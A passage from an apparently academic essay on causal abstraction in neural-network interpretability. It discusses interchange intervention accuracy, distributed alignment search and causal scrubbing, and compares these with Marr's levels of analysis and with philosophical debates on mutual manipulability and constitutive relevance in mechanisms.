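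That second check matters because coordinates with a perfect IIA can still have a finer structure. In the same paper, Geiger and colleagues tested a language model, BERT, that judged whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". Some coordinates behaved like a variable for whether one word entails the other, with an IIA of 1.00. But the same coordinates split almost perfectly (0.97 to 0.98) into parts that represented the identities of the words. So the model had both words available at that point, and later layers could still work out the relation between them.

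The equality figures have some weaknesses. They come from the pairs used to train R, and each is the best of three runs. All nine figures for the search through neighbouring units are also identical to those the paper reports for BERT, a different network on a different task, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, repeated the equality experiment and tested on new pairs. Over ten runs, DAS reached a mean IIA of 0.997, so the original result holds up. But their own method, PLOT, reached 0.993 without learning a rotation. It measures how swapping each of the 48 hidden units affects the output, matches these effects to those of setting each variable in the algorithm, and combines the best-matching units. Its swaps are looser than ordinary ones, since it moves each unit towards its source value by an adjustable amount and can overshoot.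 Even so, the low scores in the last column are probably due more to a weak search than to the lack of a rotation. A change of coordinates is more clearly needed in their experiment with a network that adds 4-bit numbers. In the search for the carried digits, PLOT reached at most 0.79 on the original units, while DAS reached 0.99.

Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on networks with random weights, which solve the equality task no better than chance. IIA stayed at chance in small networks, which they take as a sign that DAS can't create new behaviour out of random structure. But IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, which is less reassuring because those networks still couldn't do the task.

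### What a high IIA establishes

IIA compares only outputs, while the definition of constructive abstraction compares complete states. Suppose we add a variable E to the equality circuit. E tests whether A1 equals A4 and has no arrow to the answer, and we assign it to a unit that is always 0. Every swap leaves the outputs of both the circuit and the network unchanged, so the IIA for E is 100%. The formal condition still fails, because a constant unit can't represent both values of E.

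Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, stress that the test uses little of the algorithm. IIA depends on the algorithm's variables, mechanisms and arrows only through the answer it gives after a swap. Their method therefore uses no algorithm. For a four-choice question, a researcher normally writes a program that finds the right option, records its position and returns its label. Muratore and Mathis only list the four labels and state that a swap should move the answer to the source's position. On one such task with the language model Gemma-2-2B, their best IIA for the position was 92%, against 93% for DAS, and the two methods did equally well when given the same data and amount of training. If a method can reach the same score without specifying how the position is found, the score can't confirm that the network finds it the way the program does. They add that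 the coordinates that pass the test need not be unique, and that a swap may change the output by a route unrelated to the variable.

Swapping several variables at once makes the test more demanding. For example, a network might have five identical units, each testing whether a number is between 5 and 10, and an output that follows the majority. The proposed algorithm also has five variables, but two test "at least 5", two test "at most 10", and one tests both. It returns "true" if at least four of the five are true. No single swap changes the answer in either model, so the IIA for single swaps is 100%. But with 1 as the base and 18 as the source, swapping both "at least 5" variables together gives the algorithm four true variables, so it returns "true". In the network, all five units are still false, so the output is false.

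Chang and colleagues give another reason why a high IIA does not establish an exact or constructive abstraction. DAS and PLOT each find an *intervention handle*, an instruction about which activations to change and how. An abstraction also needs a map from the network's states to the values of the algorithm's variables, which a handle does not provide. They conclude that a high IIA supports the proposed correspondence only on the pairs tested.

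Interchange interventions only use activations that some input produces, so even a complete test would leave part of the definition unchecked. Lorenz and Tull call the weaker relation that this test establishes *interchange abstraction*, and show that it is constructive abstraction restricted to those activations.

Sampling adds ordinary statistical uncertainty. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats IIA as an estimate of an average over some stated population of inputs and interventions. For n pairs drawn at random, the estimate is within

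√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, that is about 4 percentage points for 1,000 pairs and 1 point for 19,200. The formula assumes that the researcher fixes n beforehand, and fails for someone who watches the score and stops when it looks good. Rare failures are easy to miss as well. If all 19,200 pairs agree, the true failure rate could still be about 1 in 6,400. The choice of population matters too: an algorithm may fit well when each variable has a one-in-ten chance of being swapped and badly when the chance is one in two.

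A middling IIA is harder to interpret because it doesn't show where the failures are. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to compute "(o1 and o2) or o3" from three true-or-false conditions. DAS found coordinates in a middle layer that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. To locate the failures, they linked two inputs whenever swaps between them worked in both directions, and found two densely linked groups. "o1 and o2" was true in one group and false in the other, where the answer was therefore o3. Swaps worked well within each group but badly between them.

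We would expect this pattern if the coordinates held o3 rather than the answer. If each condition is true half the time, independently of the others, coordinates that held only o3 would score 0.81, close to the measured 0.78. The measured score therefore did not mean that the network followed the proposed algorithm 78% of the time. The algorithm lacked a variable for "o1 and o2", and after Li and colleagues added it, DAS found coordinates that matched it almost perfectly.

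The formal theory allows stricter scores than IIA. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues define approximate abstraction by three choices: how to measure the similarity of two states, how likely each intervention is, and how to summarise the results. IIA counts two states as similar if their outputs agree, and averages the results. A stricter score could compare all the variables or report the worst case, where a single failure would be enough to reject the algorithm.

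### Causal scrubbing and locally consistent abstractions

Researchers have also tested high-level descriptions in other ways, and these tests give conflicting results. *Causal scrubbing*, a method from 2022, intervenes only on the network, not on the algorithm. It replaces the network's activations with those from other inputs, but only where the algorithm's variables have the same values on both inputs. If the algorithm is right, these replacements should not change the network's output. The test for *locally consistent abstractions* uses an explicit map from activations to variables and checks one step at a time. Mapping activations to the values of a variable's parents and then applying the algorithm's mechanism should give the same value as running that step in the network and then mapping the resulting activations.

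Some hypotheses pass causal scrubbing and fail the other tests. One extreme example is the hypothesis that every part of the network stores the whole input until the last step works out the answer. Under this hypothesis, two different inputs never have the same values, so causal scrubbing permits no replacements and can't find a fault. Interchange interventions mix different inputs, and will usually show that the hypothesis is wrong.

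A claimed abstraction can also pass interchange interventions but fail causal scrubbing, because causal scrubbing treats each path through the network separately. Suppose that A influences B and C, B also influences C, and both B and C influence the output. Fixing B and C blocks A's influence on the output, so an interchange intervention can combine the effects of at most two inputs. But three paths lead from A to the output, and causal scrubbing can send a different input along each. This may produce combinations of activations on which the claimed algorithm fails.

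Local checks differ from both in what they require of the algorithm. If a network contains two copies of a circuit and averages their results, an algorithm that describes only one copy will often pass a local check, since each of its steps occurs in the network. It fails under interchange interventions because swapping one copy moves the average only part of the way to the value the algorithm predicts. An algorithm with the useless variable E passes interchange interventions and causal scrubbing, which test only the output, but fails a local check because no map from E's unit gives the right values.

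Small errors also affect local checks and IIA differently. If a network simulated a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, and the algorithm did the same calculation with slightly less precise numbers, each step would match almost perfectly. Over a long run, though, the small differences would grow until the two outputs had nothing in common. The algorithm would then count as a nearly correct description of the network under local checks but as a wrong one under IIA.

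## Does causal abstraction formalise Marr's levels of analysis?

The tests in the previous section check whether an algorithm correctly describes a network, which sounds like a question about two of Marr's levels. Geiger and colleagues treat it that way in *Causal Abstraction*, where they aim for Marr's algorithmic level. They place this level between low-level details, such as a mind's biochemistry or a network's weights, and the mapping from inputs to outputs. The paper doesn't claim to formalise all three levels, but its definitions contain most of what such a claim would need.

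### Three levels as three causal models

The equality circuit is a constructive abstraction of the thirteen-unit network, so here we can define and check the relation between algorithm and hardware. Marr held that different hardware can run the same algorithm, and the definition allows this because many low-level models can share one abstraction. Suppose we double the weights into H1 to H4 and halve the weights out of them. The activations of H1 to H4 double, but H1 and H2 are still equal exactly when X1 and X2 are, and the output stays the same, so the circuit is also an abstraction of the new network.

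This fits Bechtel and Shagrir's view that research at the algorithmic level looks for *design principles*, or patterns of organisation that produce the same result in many different materials. One of their examples comes from cell biology, where two components often inhibit each other. Using computer models, Tyson and his collaborators showed that this arrangement can act as a switch under a wide range of conditions. It needs a strong input to turn on, and turns off only when the input falls much lower. The diagram of the switch shows two nodes inhibiting each other but does not specify which molecules they are. In causal abstraction terms, the diagram is a high-level model with many possible low-level models.

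The top level can also be a causal model because, as Geiger and colleagues point out, any behaviour can be represented by connecting input variables directly to output variables. For the equality circuit, we marginalise B1 and B2 and merge the four inputs into one variable with sixteen values. This leaves a two-variable chain with an arrow from the input to C, where C is 1 if an even number of the inputs are 1. The rival circuit, which compares A1 with A3 and A2 with A4, reduces to the same chain, so the two algorithms compute the same function, again as Marr said they could. Since we can apply one abstraction after another, the chain is also an abstraction of the network. Marr's three levels then become three causal models, each an abstraction of the one below it.

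The chain also helps sort methods by level. If the base and the source are the same input, an interchange intervention changes nothing, and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is ordinary accuracy. A less obvious case is LIME, a 2016 method that fits a simple model, such as a decision tree, to a network's outputs on inputs close to a chosen one. LIME compares only outputs, so it gives the same explanation for two networks that behave alike but work differently inside. The tree may have many internal steps, which a reader could easily mistake for the network's own. Geiger's group shows that LIME's score measures how well a two-variable chain approximates the network near the chosen input.

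### Why the system computes this function

A two-variable chain specifies which function a system computes. Marr's computational level also covers why the system computes it ("what the device does and why"), and Bechtel and Shagrir argue that most commentators have left out the why. They illustrate it with a brainstem network that helps to control the eyes. The network converts signals that code the eye's velocity into signals that code its position, which mathematically is integration, or adding up velocity over time. It integrates because the eye's change in position is itself the integral of its velocity. If the network factorised numbers instead, the eye would end up in the wrong place. This relation between velocity and position also helped researchers identify the function. Recordings had shown velocity pulses going in and position codes coming out, and theorists quickly inferred that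 the network must integrate.

A chain for this network would contain the integration but not the eye. This matters because Marr's "why" can have different answers even when the chain is the same. The equality circuit outputs 1 exactly when an even number of its inputs are 1, so an engineer could use it to detect errors in messages. The sender adds a fourth digit to every three so that the number of 1s is even. If noise flips one digit, the number becomes odd and the circuit outputs 0. A subject in the psychologists' task computes the same function, but does so because the experimenter counts "yes" as correct when both pairs match or neither does. The network, the circuit and the chain can be identical in the two cases, and so can every abstraction relation between them.

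One could reply that a causal model can also include a system's surroundings. Geiger and colleagues describe one based on CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews for testing explanations of AI models. It includes the food, service, noise and ambiance of a meal, the text of the review, the units of a network that reads the text, and the star rating the network predicts. Marginalising everything except the food and the rating leaves a model of how food quality affects the prediction. A model of eye movement could likewise include both the brainstem and the eye. The high-level mechanism "the output is the integral of the input" would then correctly describe both the brainstem network and the moving eye. Bechtel and Shagrir's answer to the "why" question is a match of this kind between the structure of the system and that of its surroundings. They add that the match is never exact, but abstraction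 can be approximate too.

This reply recovers much of the "why", but not all of it. Integration also relates the flow of water into a bath to the amount of water in it, so the brainstem network matches the bath as well as it matches the eye. The eye is the relevant match because the network's output moves it, and because the animal needs it to point in the right direction. A large enough causal model can include the network's effect on the eye, and can predict how far the eye would miss if the network computed something else. But the animal's need sets a standard for which outcomes count as successes, and a relation between two causal models does not supply that standard.

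The standard matters even for deciding what the function is. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, define Marr's top level by the *desired* transformation of inputs into outputs. If a till fails to carry once in every thousand sums, its exact two-variable chain includes the mistakes, but Marr would still describe it as an adding machine. Addition is a very good approximate abstraction of the till, but the function that includes the mistakes fits even better, so we prefer addition because shops need correct sums.

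Research on language models gives an example of using the "why" to predict behaviour. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) take the computational level of such a model to be its training objective, which is mainly to predict the next piece of a text. This suggests that a model will do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where that should make no difference. McCoy and colleagues had confirmed this in 2024 with GPT-4. When it counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% if the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. A complete input-output model of GPT-4 would include all these errors but not explain why they follow this pattern.

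Not everyone includes the "why" in Marr's computational level. For example, *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, equates that level with the mapping from inputs to outputs. On that reading, the two-variable chain captures the whole level. But that reading is hard to reconcile with Marr's discussion of the cash register, which is mostly about why addition is the right operation for shopping.

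### Grain and kind

Marr's levels correspond to different questions, whereas causal abstraction is a single relation that we can apply repeatedly as long as there is detail left to remove. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues cite Marr for the idea that people describe computations in varying amounts of detail. Their example is stochastic gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly changing its weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. Adam is a more specific version, with its own rule for adjusting the size of the changes. Someone who programs Adam must specify still more, such as the learning rate, which scales every change.

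These three descriptions differ in detail, but they all belong to Marr's algorithmic level because they describe how the training works, rather than what it is for or which chips run it. The same is true of two of the descriptions of bubble sort in an earlier section, one with every comparison and one with only the list after each pass. So a more abstract description is not always at a higher level in Marr's sense, and we can't get his three levels by counting abstractions.

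Researchers who use Marr's terms can overlook this difference. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) studies networks trained to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. Earlier analyses had disagreed about how such networks work. The paper argues that their circuits differ but share a more abstract algorithm, which is a good example of multiple realisation. However, it places this algorithm at Marr's computational level, although a procedure for adding belongs to the algorithmic level however abstract it is. The mistake does little harm there, because the paper uses Marr's levels only to interpret its results afterwards.

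Causal abstraction does provide one boundary between levels that is more than a difference in grain. A two-variable chain has nothing between input and output to intervene on, so it only predicts what happens when the input changes. A model with an intermediate variable also predicts what happens when someone changes that variable, and an interchange intervention can prove the model wrong. This separates a description of what is computed from a description of how, even when both use the same formula. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) makes the general point that using a particular formalism doesn't commit a researcher to a particular level. Psychologists define the equality task as two comparisons followed by a comparison of their results, so the formula for the circuit could simply state the task. It becomes a claim about an algorithm only when someone adds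 that a state inside the subject corresponds to B1.

There is no similar boundary between algorithm and implementation, but Marr's own scheme may not have a fixed one either. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) applies the scheme to DQN, a 2015 system that learned to play Atari games, and the same neural network counts as implementation in one analysis and as algorithm in another. When the whole system is analysed, the goal is to get as much reward as possible, and the algorithm is Q-learning, which estimates how much future reward each action will bring. The network that makes these estimates is part of the implementation. When only the image-processing part is analysed, the goal is to turn an image into a compact description that stays the same when things in the image move. The algorithm is then a convolutional network, a type of network suited to images,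 and the implementation concerns the chips that run it.

If "algorithm" and "implementation" are roles that one description can have relative to another, a relation between models is a natural way to define them. Having exactly three levels also matters less than it seems. Hamrick and Mohamed considered splitting the algorithmic level in two, as Marr and Tomaso Poggio had done in a four-level version in 1976, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* splits the implementation level into three. However, Marr's lowest level concerns the physical form of a device, and a model is not physical just because it is more detailed than another. The thirteen-unit network, for example, is only a list of calculations that a person could do with pencil and paper.

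### Variables without meanings

Marr's middle level is about representations as well as algorithms, and a representation stands for something. Meaning also matters at the top level. Bechtel and Shagrir note that for Marr, the computational description of an adding machine includes the fact that its inputs and outputs represent numbers. The definition of a causal model requires only that each variable have possible values and a mechanism, so it leaves out what the variable represents. The same causal model can describe both the error detector, where B1 = 1 means that two digits of a message agree, and a subject comparing shapes, where B1 = 1 means that the shapes are the same.

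Geiger and colleagues reply that the meanings of an algorithm's inputs and outputs can determine what the variables between them represent, and that the corresponding parts of the network then represent the same things. Suppose we already know that A3 and A4 represent the expressions on two faces. B2 is 1 exactly when the expressions match, and C uses B2 to reach the answer, so it is natural to take B2 to represent that they match. Because H3 and H4 together correspond to B2, they jointly represent this too. This account does not explain how the inputs got their meaning, a problem they set aside, and philosophers disagree about whether a causal role is enough to give a state its content.

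The gap matters in practice for work on trained networks. Davies and Khakzar observe that, without some interpretation, anyone can apply Marr's levels to such a network by calling its activations "representations" and its calculations "the algorithm", which would be true but uninformative. Causal abstraction allows this trivial answer too, because every causal model is an abstraction of itself. Davies and Khakzar divide Marr's middle level into *semantic interpretation*, which identifies the properties a network represents, and *algorithmic interpretation*, which identifies the operations it performs on them. An interchange intervention tests a combination of the two. It can show that the network uses some pattern of activations in the way the algorithm uses B1, but to describe that pattern as "the first pair matches", the researcher must know what the inputs stand for.

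Representation involves format as well as meaning. Marr counted decimal and binary numerals as different representations of the same number, but decimal digits can be translated into binary ones without losing information. If we allow every reversible map as a translation, two stores that hold the same numbers in these two formats are equivalent, and we lose a distinction that Marr made at the algorithmic level.

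Allowing only linear maps would preserve this distinction, because the change from decimal to binary digits is not linear. If it were, doubling the decimal digit would double each binary digit. But one is written 1 in both formats, while two is 2 in decimal and 10 in binary. So the choice of translations, which Geiger's group leaves open, also affects how much of Marr's notion of representation the theory keeps.

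### Do neural networks blur algorithm and implementation?

Writers on AI don't agree about which of Marr's levels their methods belong to. In Ku and colleagues' scheme, researchers study the algorithmic level mainly through behaviour. For example, models that process both images and text are very accurate at finding an object that stands out, but when they have to search for a combination of features, such as a red square among red circles and blue squares, they do worse as the number of objects grows. People show the same pattern, which psychologists take as evidence that the features of different objects interfere when a system processes many objects at once. Ku and colleagues put *activation patching*, which usually means interchange interventions, at the implementation level, whereas Geiger and colleagues use the same operation to test claims about the algorithm.

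Both classifications are reasonable, because the operation changes activations but the test compares the result with an algorithm. An example from He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) shows how the two levels are connected. At the algorithmic level, a researcher might claim that a language model finds the subject of a sentence, determines whether it is singular or plural, and chooses the verb to match. At the implementation level, the claim might be that certain neurons encode whether the subject is singular or plural. In causal abstraction, this second claim links the levels by assigning a group of units to a variable of the algorithm. Testing it properly also requires specifying what the algorithm does with that variable. Behavioural evidence can rule out many algorithms, but it can't distinguish between two that give the same outputs, including the same mistakes, on every input.

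Ku and colleagues also claim that neural networks blur the line between the algorithmic and implementation levels, so some explanations will have components that cross it. They don't argue for this in detail, and the claim could mean several things.

A neural network could be both an algorithm and an implementation. It is a series of multiplications and additions that many kinds of chip can run, and it may also implement the equality algorithm. These roles are compatible under causal abstraction, because a model is high-level or low-level only relative to another model. The network is high-level relative to the chip and low-level relative to the equality algorithm.

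Or the claim could be that no particular units correspond to a step of the algorithm, because each unit takes part in several steps. Causal abstraction makes this worry precise enough to test. Distributed alignment search looks for a rotation of the activations in which each variable of the algorithm has its own coordinates, and in the equality experiment it found one. If only a very complicated translation between activations and variables worked, it would be less clear that the network itself implemented the algorithm.

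The claim that networks blur the algorithmic and implementational levels survives for explanations that need both levels at once. An algorithm may describe a network well on most inputs and fail on others, and explaining the failures then requires looking at the units. In the thirteen-unit network, the circuit fails only when someone sets units to values that no input produces, but in a trained network such failures can occur on ordinary inputs. Approximate abstraction gives a way to measure how often they occur, which makes the claim more precise but doesn't refute it. How much networks blur the two levels then depends on the network and on how much error one tolerates.

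### A verdict for each pair of levels

Causal abstraction comes close to formalising the relation between Marr's levels of algorithm and implementation. It sets a condition for implementing an algorithm that a network can fail to meet, and it allows different networks to implement the same algorithm. However, Geiger and colleagues define implementation as a relation between two mathematical objects, so applying their definition to a brain requires a causal model of the brain. Marr's lowest level is about the brain itself, and the definition doesn't establish whether the model describes the brain correctly.

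Causal abstraction formalises about half of what Marr meant by the computational and algorithmic levels. It makes precise the idea that several algorithms can compute the same function, and it distinguishes what a system computes from how it does so by their different consequences under intervention. Marr also wanted the computational level to explain why the system computes that function. A larger causal model could include facts used in that explanation, but the explanation also needs a standard of success, which the theory does not provide.

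Causal abstraction holds too easily between the computational and implementation levels. A researcher can usefully check that a network computes a function without knowing its algorithm. But even a network with random weights can be abstracted to a two-variable chain from input to output. Such a network has no computational level in Marr's full sense, because there is no task for which its function is the right one.

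## Does it formalise the levels of mechanism?

Levels of mechanism relate a whole to its working parts, so using them requires a way to tell the working parts from the rest. Craver proposed a test for this in *Explaining the Brain* (2007) that, like causal abstraction, relies on interventions. After more than a decade of criticism, he and two colleagues revised the test into a form that causal abstraction can express quite closely, but some philosophers doubt that the revised test is still about wholes and parts.

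### Mutual manipulability

The roundworm *C. elegans* backs away when something touches its head. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, use this worm to explain how neuroscientists find out which parts of an animal contribute to what it does. They describe three kinds of experiment:

- Silence or remove a part, such as the touch-sensing neuron ALML, and see whether the worm still backs up.
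- Stimulate the neuron with an electric current and see whether the worm backs up.
- Touch the worm's head and record from the neuron while the worm backs up.

The first two experiments are "bottom-up", because they change a part and observe the whole. The third is "top-down". Craver's *mutual manipulability* test combines the two directions. Let φ be the activity of a part (the neuron's firing) and ψ the activity of the whole (the worm's backing up). φ is constitutively relevant to ψ if the neuron is part of the worm, some intervention on φ changes ψ, and some intervention on ψ changes φ.

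Influence in one direction isn't enough to make something part of a mechanism. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, quote Craver's example of blood flow in the brain. Starting a cognitive task increases the blood flow, but preventing the increase would not stop anyone from performing the task, so Craver concludes that the increase is not part of the mechanism.

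Craver took his notion of intervention from Woodward, who defined an *ideal* intervention on one variable as one that can affect a second variable only through the first. For example, we can't use a drug that calms patients and separately lowers their blood pressure to show that being calm lowers blood pressure.

### Can anyone intervene on a whole?

The worm's backing up consists of what its neurons and muscles do, so an intervention on the whole behaviour always changes what some of these parts do. Philosophers call an intervention *fat-handed* when it changes more than its target in this way. Baumgartner and Gebharter argue in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (2016) that Craver's test fails for this reason if we combine it with Woodward's theory.

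Baumgartner and Gebharter consider three ways to understand a top-down experiment. The intervention might change the whole, which then changes the neuron; it might change the neuron, which then changes the whole; or it might change both separately. The first two treat a whole and its own part as cause and effect, which most people in this debate reject. As David Lewis put it, speaking a whole sentence doesn't cause one to speak its first half. The third breaks Woodward's rule that an intervention must not affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the cause. Baumgartner and Gebharter conclude that the test implies either that nothing is constitutively relevant to anything, or that constitution is a form of causation.

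Craver and colleagues accept that there is a problem but dislike the word "fat-handed". A better drug might calm patients without directly affecting their blood pressure, but no technique could change the worm's backing up without changing some of its parts, because the parts belong to what the experimenter is changing.

Romero (2015), in *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms*, finds the same conflict but thinks it is only apparent. He uses fat-handed interventions to explain how a whole and its parts can change together without either causing the other. Woodward relaxed his definition of an intervention in 2015. According to Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, the new version lets an intervention on a whole also change whatever the whole non-causally depends on. But experimenters then need to know in advance which parts the whole depends on, which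 is what the test was supposed to tell them.

Piccinini, in the blog post *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, suggests more simply that scientists manipulate a whole through its input, which then affects the parts, and manipulate a part, which then affects the whole's output through other parts. He adds in the comments that someone who pushes a cart full of groceries gives one push, not separate pushes to the cart and the groceries. Craver and Bechtel had already analysed talk of top-down causes as a mixture of this kind, with causation only within a level and constitution between levels.

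### Matched interlevel experiments

Craver, Glennan and Povich's repair makes the mixture explicit. They treat the phenomenon as a process with an input, ψin (the touch), and an output, ψout (the backward movement). A top-down experiment then intervenes on the input and records the part at a later stage:

intervention → ψin → … → φ → … → ψout

Each arrow leads from an earlier event to a later one, so no whole has to act on one of its own parts. The three kinds of experiment now test ordinary causal claims. If researchers provide the input but block φ, the output should change or fail to occur. If they stimulate φ, the output should occur. If they provide the input and the output occurs, they should also detect φ.

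A fourth condition, *matching*, requires that φ be the same kind of activity in all the experiments and that its values overlap. Suppose a touch makes a neuron fire in oscillating bursts, and a researcher then gets the worm to turn by driving the neuron at a steady 80 pulses a second. She might describe both as "activating" the neuron, but bursts and steady firing are different activities. The strength of the activity matters too. Brushing the worm's head makes the neuron ALML fire faster, and extreme overstimulation can kill ALML, but brushing never does. So we can't infer that faster firing links brushing to the neuron's death. Craver and colleagues admit that the condition is vague, since they have no general account of when two activities are of the same kind or how much their values must overlap.

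Meeting all four conditions, which they call *matched interlevel experiments*, is sufficient but not necessary to establish constitutive relevance. Removing one kidney usually doesn't change the concentration of the blood, because the other compensates, yet both kidneys help regulate it. A bicycle won't work without its bottom bracket, which holds the spindle that the pedals turn, but nobody can make the bicycle move by stimulating the bracket.

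On this account, the experiments detect *causal betweenness*. A part is constitutively relevant if its activity lies on a causal path from the mechanism's input to its output. The activities along this path make up the whole process, so the process is at a higher level than they are. The input and output mark the ends of the process and are at neither a higher nor a lower level than the mechanism.

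Aizawa (2025) objects in *Manipulationist New Mechanism* that the account covers only experiments between levels, although scientists combine these with experiments within a single level.

### What is left of constitution?

Craver and colleagues describe constitutive relevance as a kind of *causal mediation*, the statistical term for one variable passing on some or all of another's effect. Şerban (2026) makes this the main objection in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, arguing that the repair works only because it replaces wholes and parts with a sequence of causes. She examines experiments on action potentials, the electrical pulses that neurons use as signals, and finds that results meeting the formal conditions establish mediation without requiring any claim about constitution. In her view, research on mechanisms loses nothing by this, because its explanatory power comes from good methods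 for studying causal structure at many scales rather than from a special relation between wholes and parts.

Baumgartner and Casini agree that the revised account turns constitutive explanation into causal explanation, but they consider this a flaw. If the phenomenon is the relation between touch and movement, then touching the worm changes the phenomenon's input but not the phenomenon itself. Changing the phenomenon would require, for instance, rewiring the worm's brain. The only task left is the familiar one of finding the causal structure between two variables.

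Baumgartner and Casini also complain that the account can't show that any part is irrelevant, because a part that fails the conditions, like the kidney, might still be a component. By contrast, they read Craver's original test as a complete definition that sorts every part into relevant or irrelevant. They had already proposed this reading in 2017, and Craver and colleagues rejected it, pointing out that Craver's rule for irrelevance requires manipulation to fail in both directions. If it fails in only one, the rule leaves the part undecided. The blood-flow case would then be undecided too. But Craver's book excludes blood flow, so Baumgartner and Casini seem right that he wanted a stricter test.

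They prefer their own *No De-Coupling* theory. As Piccinini summarises it, a whole and its part can be changed only by interventions that affect both along separate causal paths. He objects that the paths can't be separate if one thing is part of the other. A commenter on his post replied that, in Woodward's theory, causal paths connect variables, so two variables are enough for two paths.

Kistler rejects the reduction for another reason. He argues that if constitution were only betweenness, there would be no levels, just chains of activities at some fundamental level, and he doubts that such a level exists. He accepts that the experiments directly provide only causal information, but notes that this information can concern variables at different levels. In his own procedure, researchers first build a causal model for each candidate part, then merge these models, using facts about where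 and when each activity occurs to add the relations of constitution.

This division of labour is plausible. The touch experiments show that ALML's firing lies between the touch and the movement, but anatomy shows that the neuron is inside the worm. Without the anatomical evidence, a test based on betweenness may count things as parts of the mechanism that aren't. The revised test doesn't separately require parthood, and Baumgartner and Casini report that one philosopher has used it to argue that a wearable holographic device is a constituent of its user's thinking about protein structures. Some people welcome that result, but whether they are right depends on where the boundaries of a mind are, which seems to be a further question.

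### Mediation as a three-variable chain

If constitutive relevance is a kind of mediation, causal abstraction can already describe it. Geiger and colleagues show that part of a network passes on the whole effect of the input exactly when the network can be simplified to a chain of three variables:

input → mediator → output

There must be no further arrow from the input directly to the output. They define the relevant effects by interchange interventions. When the input changes from x to x′:

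- The *total effect* is the output on x′ minus the output on x.
- The *indirect effect* is what we get by running the network on x, with the mediator held at its value on x′, and again subtracting the output on x.
- The *direct effect* is what we get by running the network on x′, with the mediator held at its value on x, and subtracting the output on x.

In the thirteen-unit equality network, let x be (1,1,1,0) and x′ be (1,0,1,0), and let H1 and H2 together be the mediator. The output is 0.01 on x and 0 on x′, so the total effect is −0.01. Copying H1 and H2 from the run on x′ into the run on x also lowers the output to 0, so the indirect effect is −0.01. If we run x′ but keep H1 and H2 at their values on x, the output stays at 0.01, so the direct effect is 0. H1 and H2 therefore pass on the whole effect of this change. Because they pass on none of the effect of a change in the second pair,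 a chain that covers every input needs all four H units as its mediator.

The same runs also satisfy the conditions for matched interlevel experiments. Changing the input from x to x′ raises H1 from 0 to 1 and changes the verdict to "alike". Holding H1 and H2 at 0 on x′ prevents that change, and setting them to 1 and 0 on x produces it. Interchange interventions meet the matching condition automatically, because they use only activations that some input produces. This suggests that they are matched interlevel experiments, though neither Craver and colleagues nor Geiger and colleagues draw this comparison.

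Ablation, or disabling part of a network, gives weaker evidence. Geiger and colleagues compare it to studies of brain lesions. They represent it by a model with an input, an output and a yes-or-no variable for whether the researcher has disabled the part. The input has no effect on this variable, so the model contains no mediator. Ablation can show that the network uses a part, but not what the part does, which is one reason for Craver to want several kinds of experiment.

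Mediation fits the revised account of levels well. The phenomenon is a relation between input and output, which causal abstraction represents as a two-variable chain. We represent the components by adding the variables in between, and recover the phenomenon by marginalising those variables. So on the process view, a whole corresponds to an arrow in the high-level model, and its parts correspond to the low-level variables between the two variables that the arrow connects.

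The existence of such an abstraction isn't informative by itself, because we can take any group of units, marginalise everything else between input and output, and get a correct three-variable model. Constitutive relevance depends on whether this model has an arrow from the input to the group and another from the group to the output. The model may also have a direct arrow from input to output, because a single neuron usually passes on only some of the effect. For the overstimulated neuron, a model that allows every firing rate has an arrow from brushing to firing and another from firing to death. If we restrict the model to rates that brushing can produce, as Geiger and colleagues' partial maps allow, the second arrow disappears.

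### Wholes without fat-handed interventions

Causal abstraction can also help explain interventions on wholes. In the equality circuit, setting B1 to 0 corresponds to setting H1 and H2 to an unequal pair of values, such as (1,0). Setting B1 doesn't cause that setting or need a second route to H1, because B1 and H1 belong to different models and no arrow joins them. Baumgartner and Gebharter's problem depends on putting a whole and its parts in the same causal diagram as separate variables.

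Nobody in this debate seems to have proposed causal abstraction as a solution, and it would leave Craver's original question unanswered. It relates interventions on B1 to interventions on H1 and H2 after someone has decided to group these units. The equation then tests whether the circuit predicts the effects of those interventions, not whether the units are parts of one thing.

In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, Kaplan and Craver (2011) propose a *model-to-mechanism mapping requirement*. The variables of an explanatory model must correspond to components, activities or other features of the mechanism, and the dependencies among the variables must correspond to causal relations among the components. This excludes formulas that predict a system's behaviour without describing the mechanism that produces it. Constructive abstraction has a similar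 requirement, since each high-level variable needs its own group of low-level variables, and interventions on these groups must have the effects that the high-level model predicts. Lorenz and Tull's mechanism-level abstraction is even closer to Kaplan and Craver's requirement, because it also matches each step of the algorithm to a particular arrangement of low-level mechanisms.

### Which groups are parts?

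Constructive abstraction applies to a whole model at once, whereas levels of mechanism are local. In the equality network, a single abstraction therefore combines several different relations:

| Step from network to circuit | Does it lead from parts to a whole? |
|---|---|
| X1 becomes A1 | No. A1 is X1 under another name. |
| H1 and H2 become B1 | Yes, if the two units count as one comparing device. |
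| K1 to K4 disappear | Yes, on the process view. They carry out the step from B1 and B2 to C. |
| Y becomes C | No. C is the same unit with fewer distinctions. |

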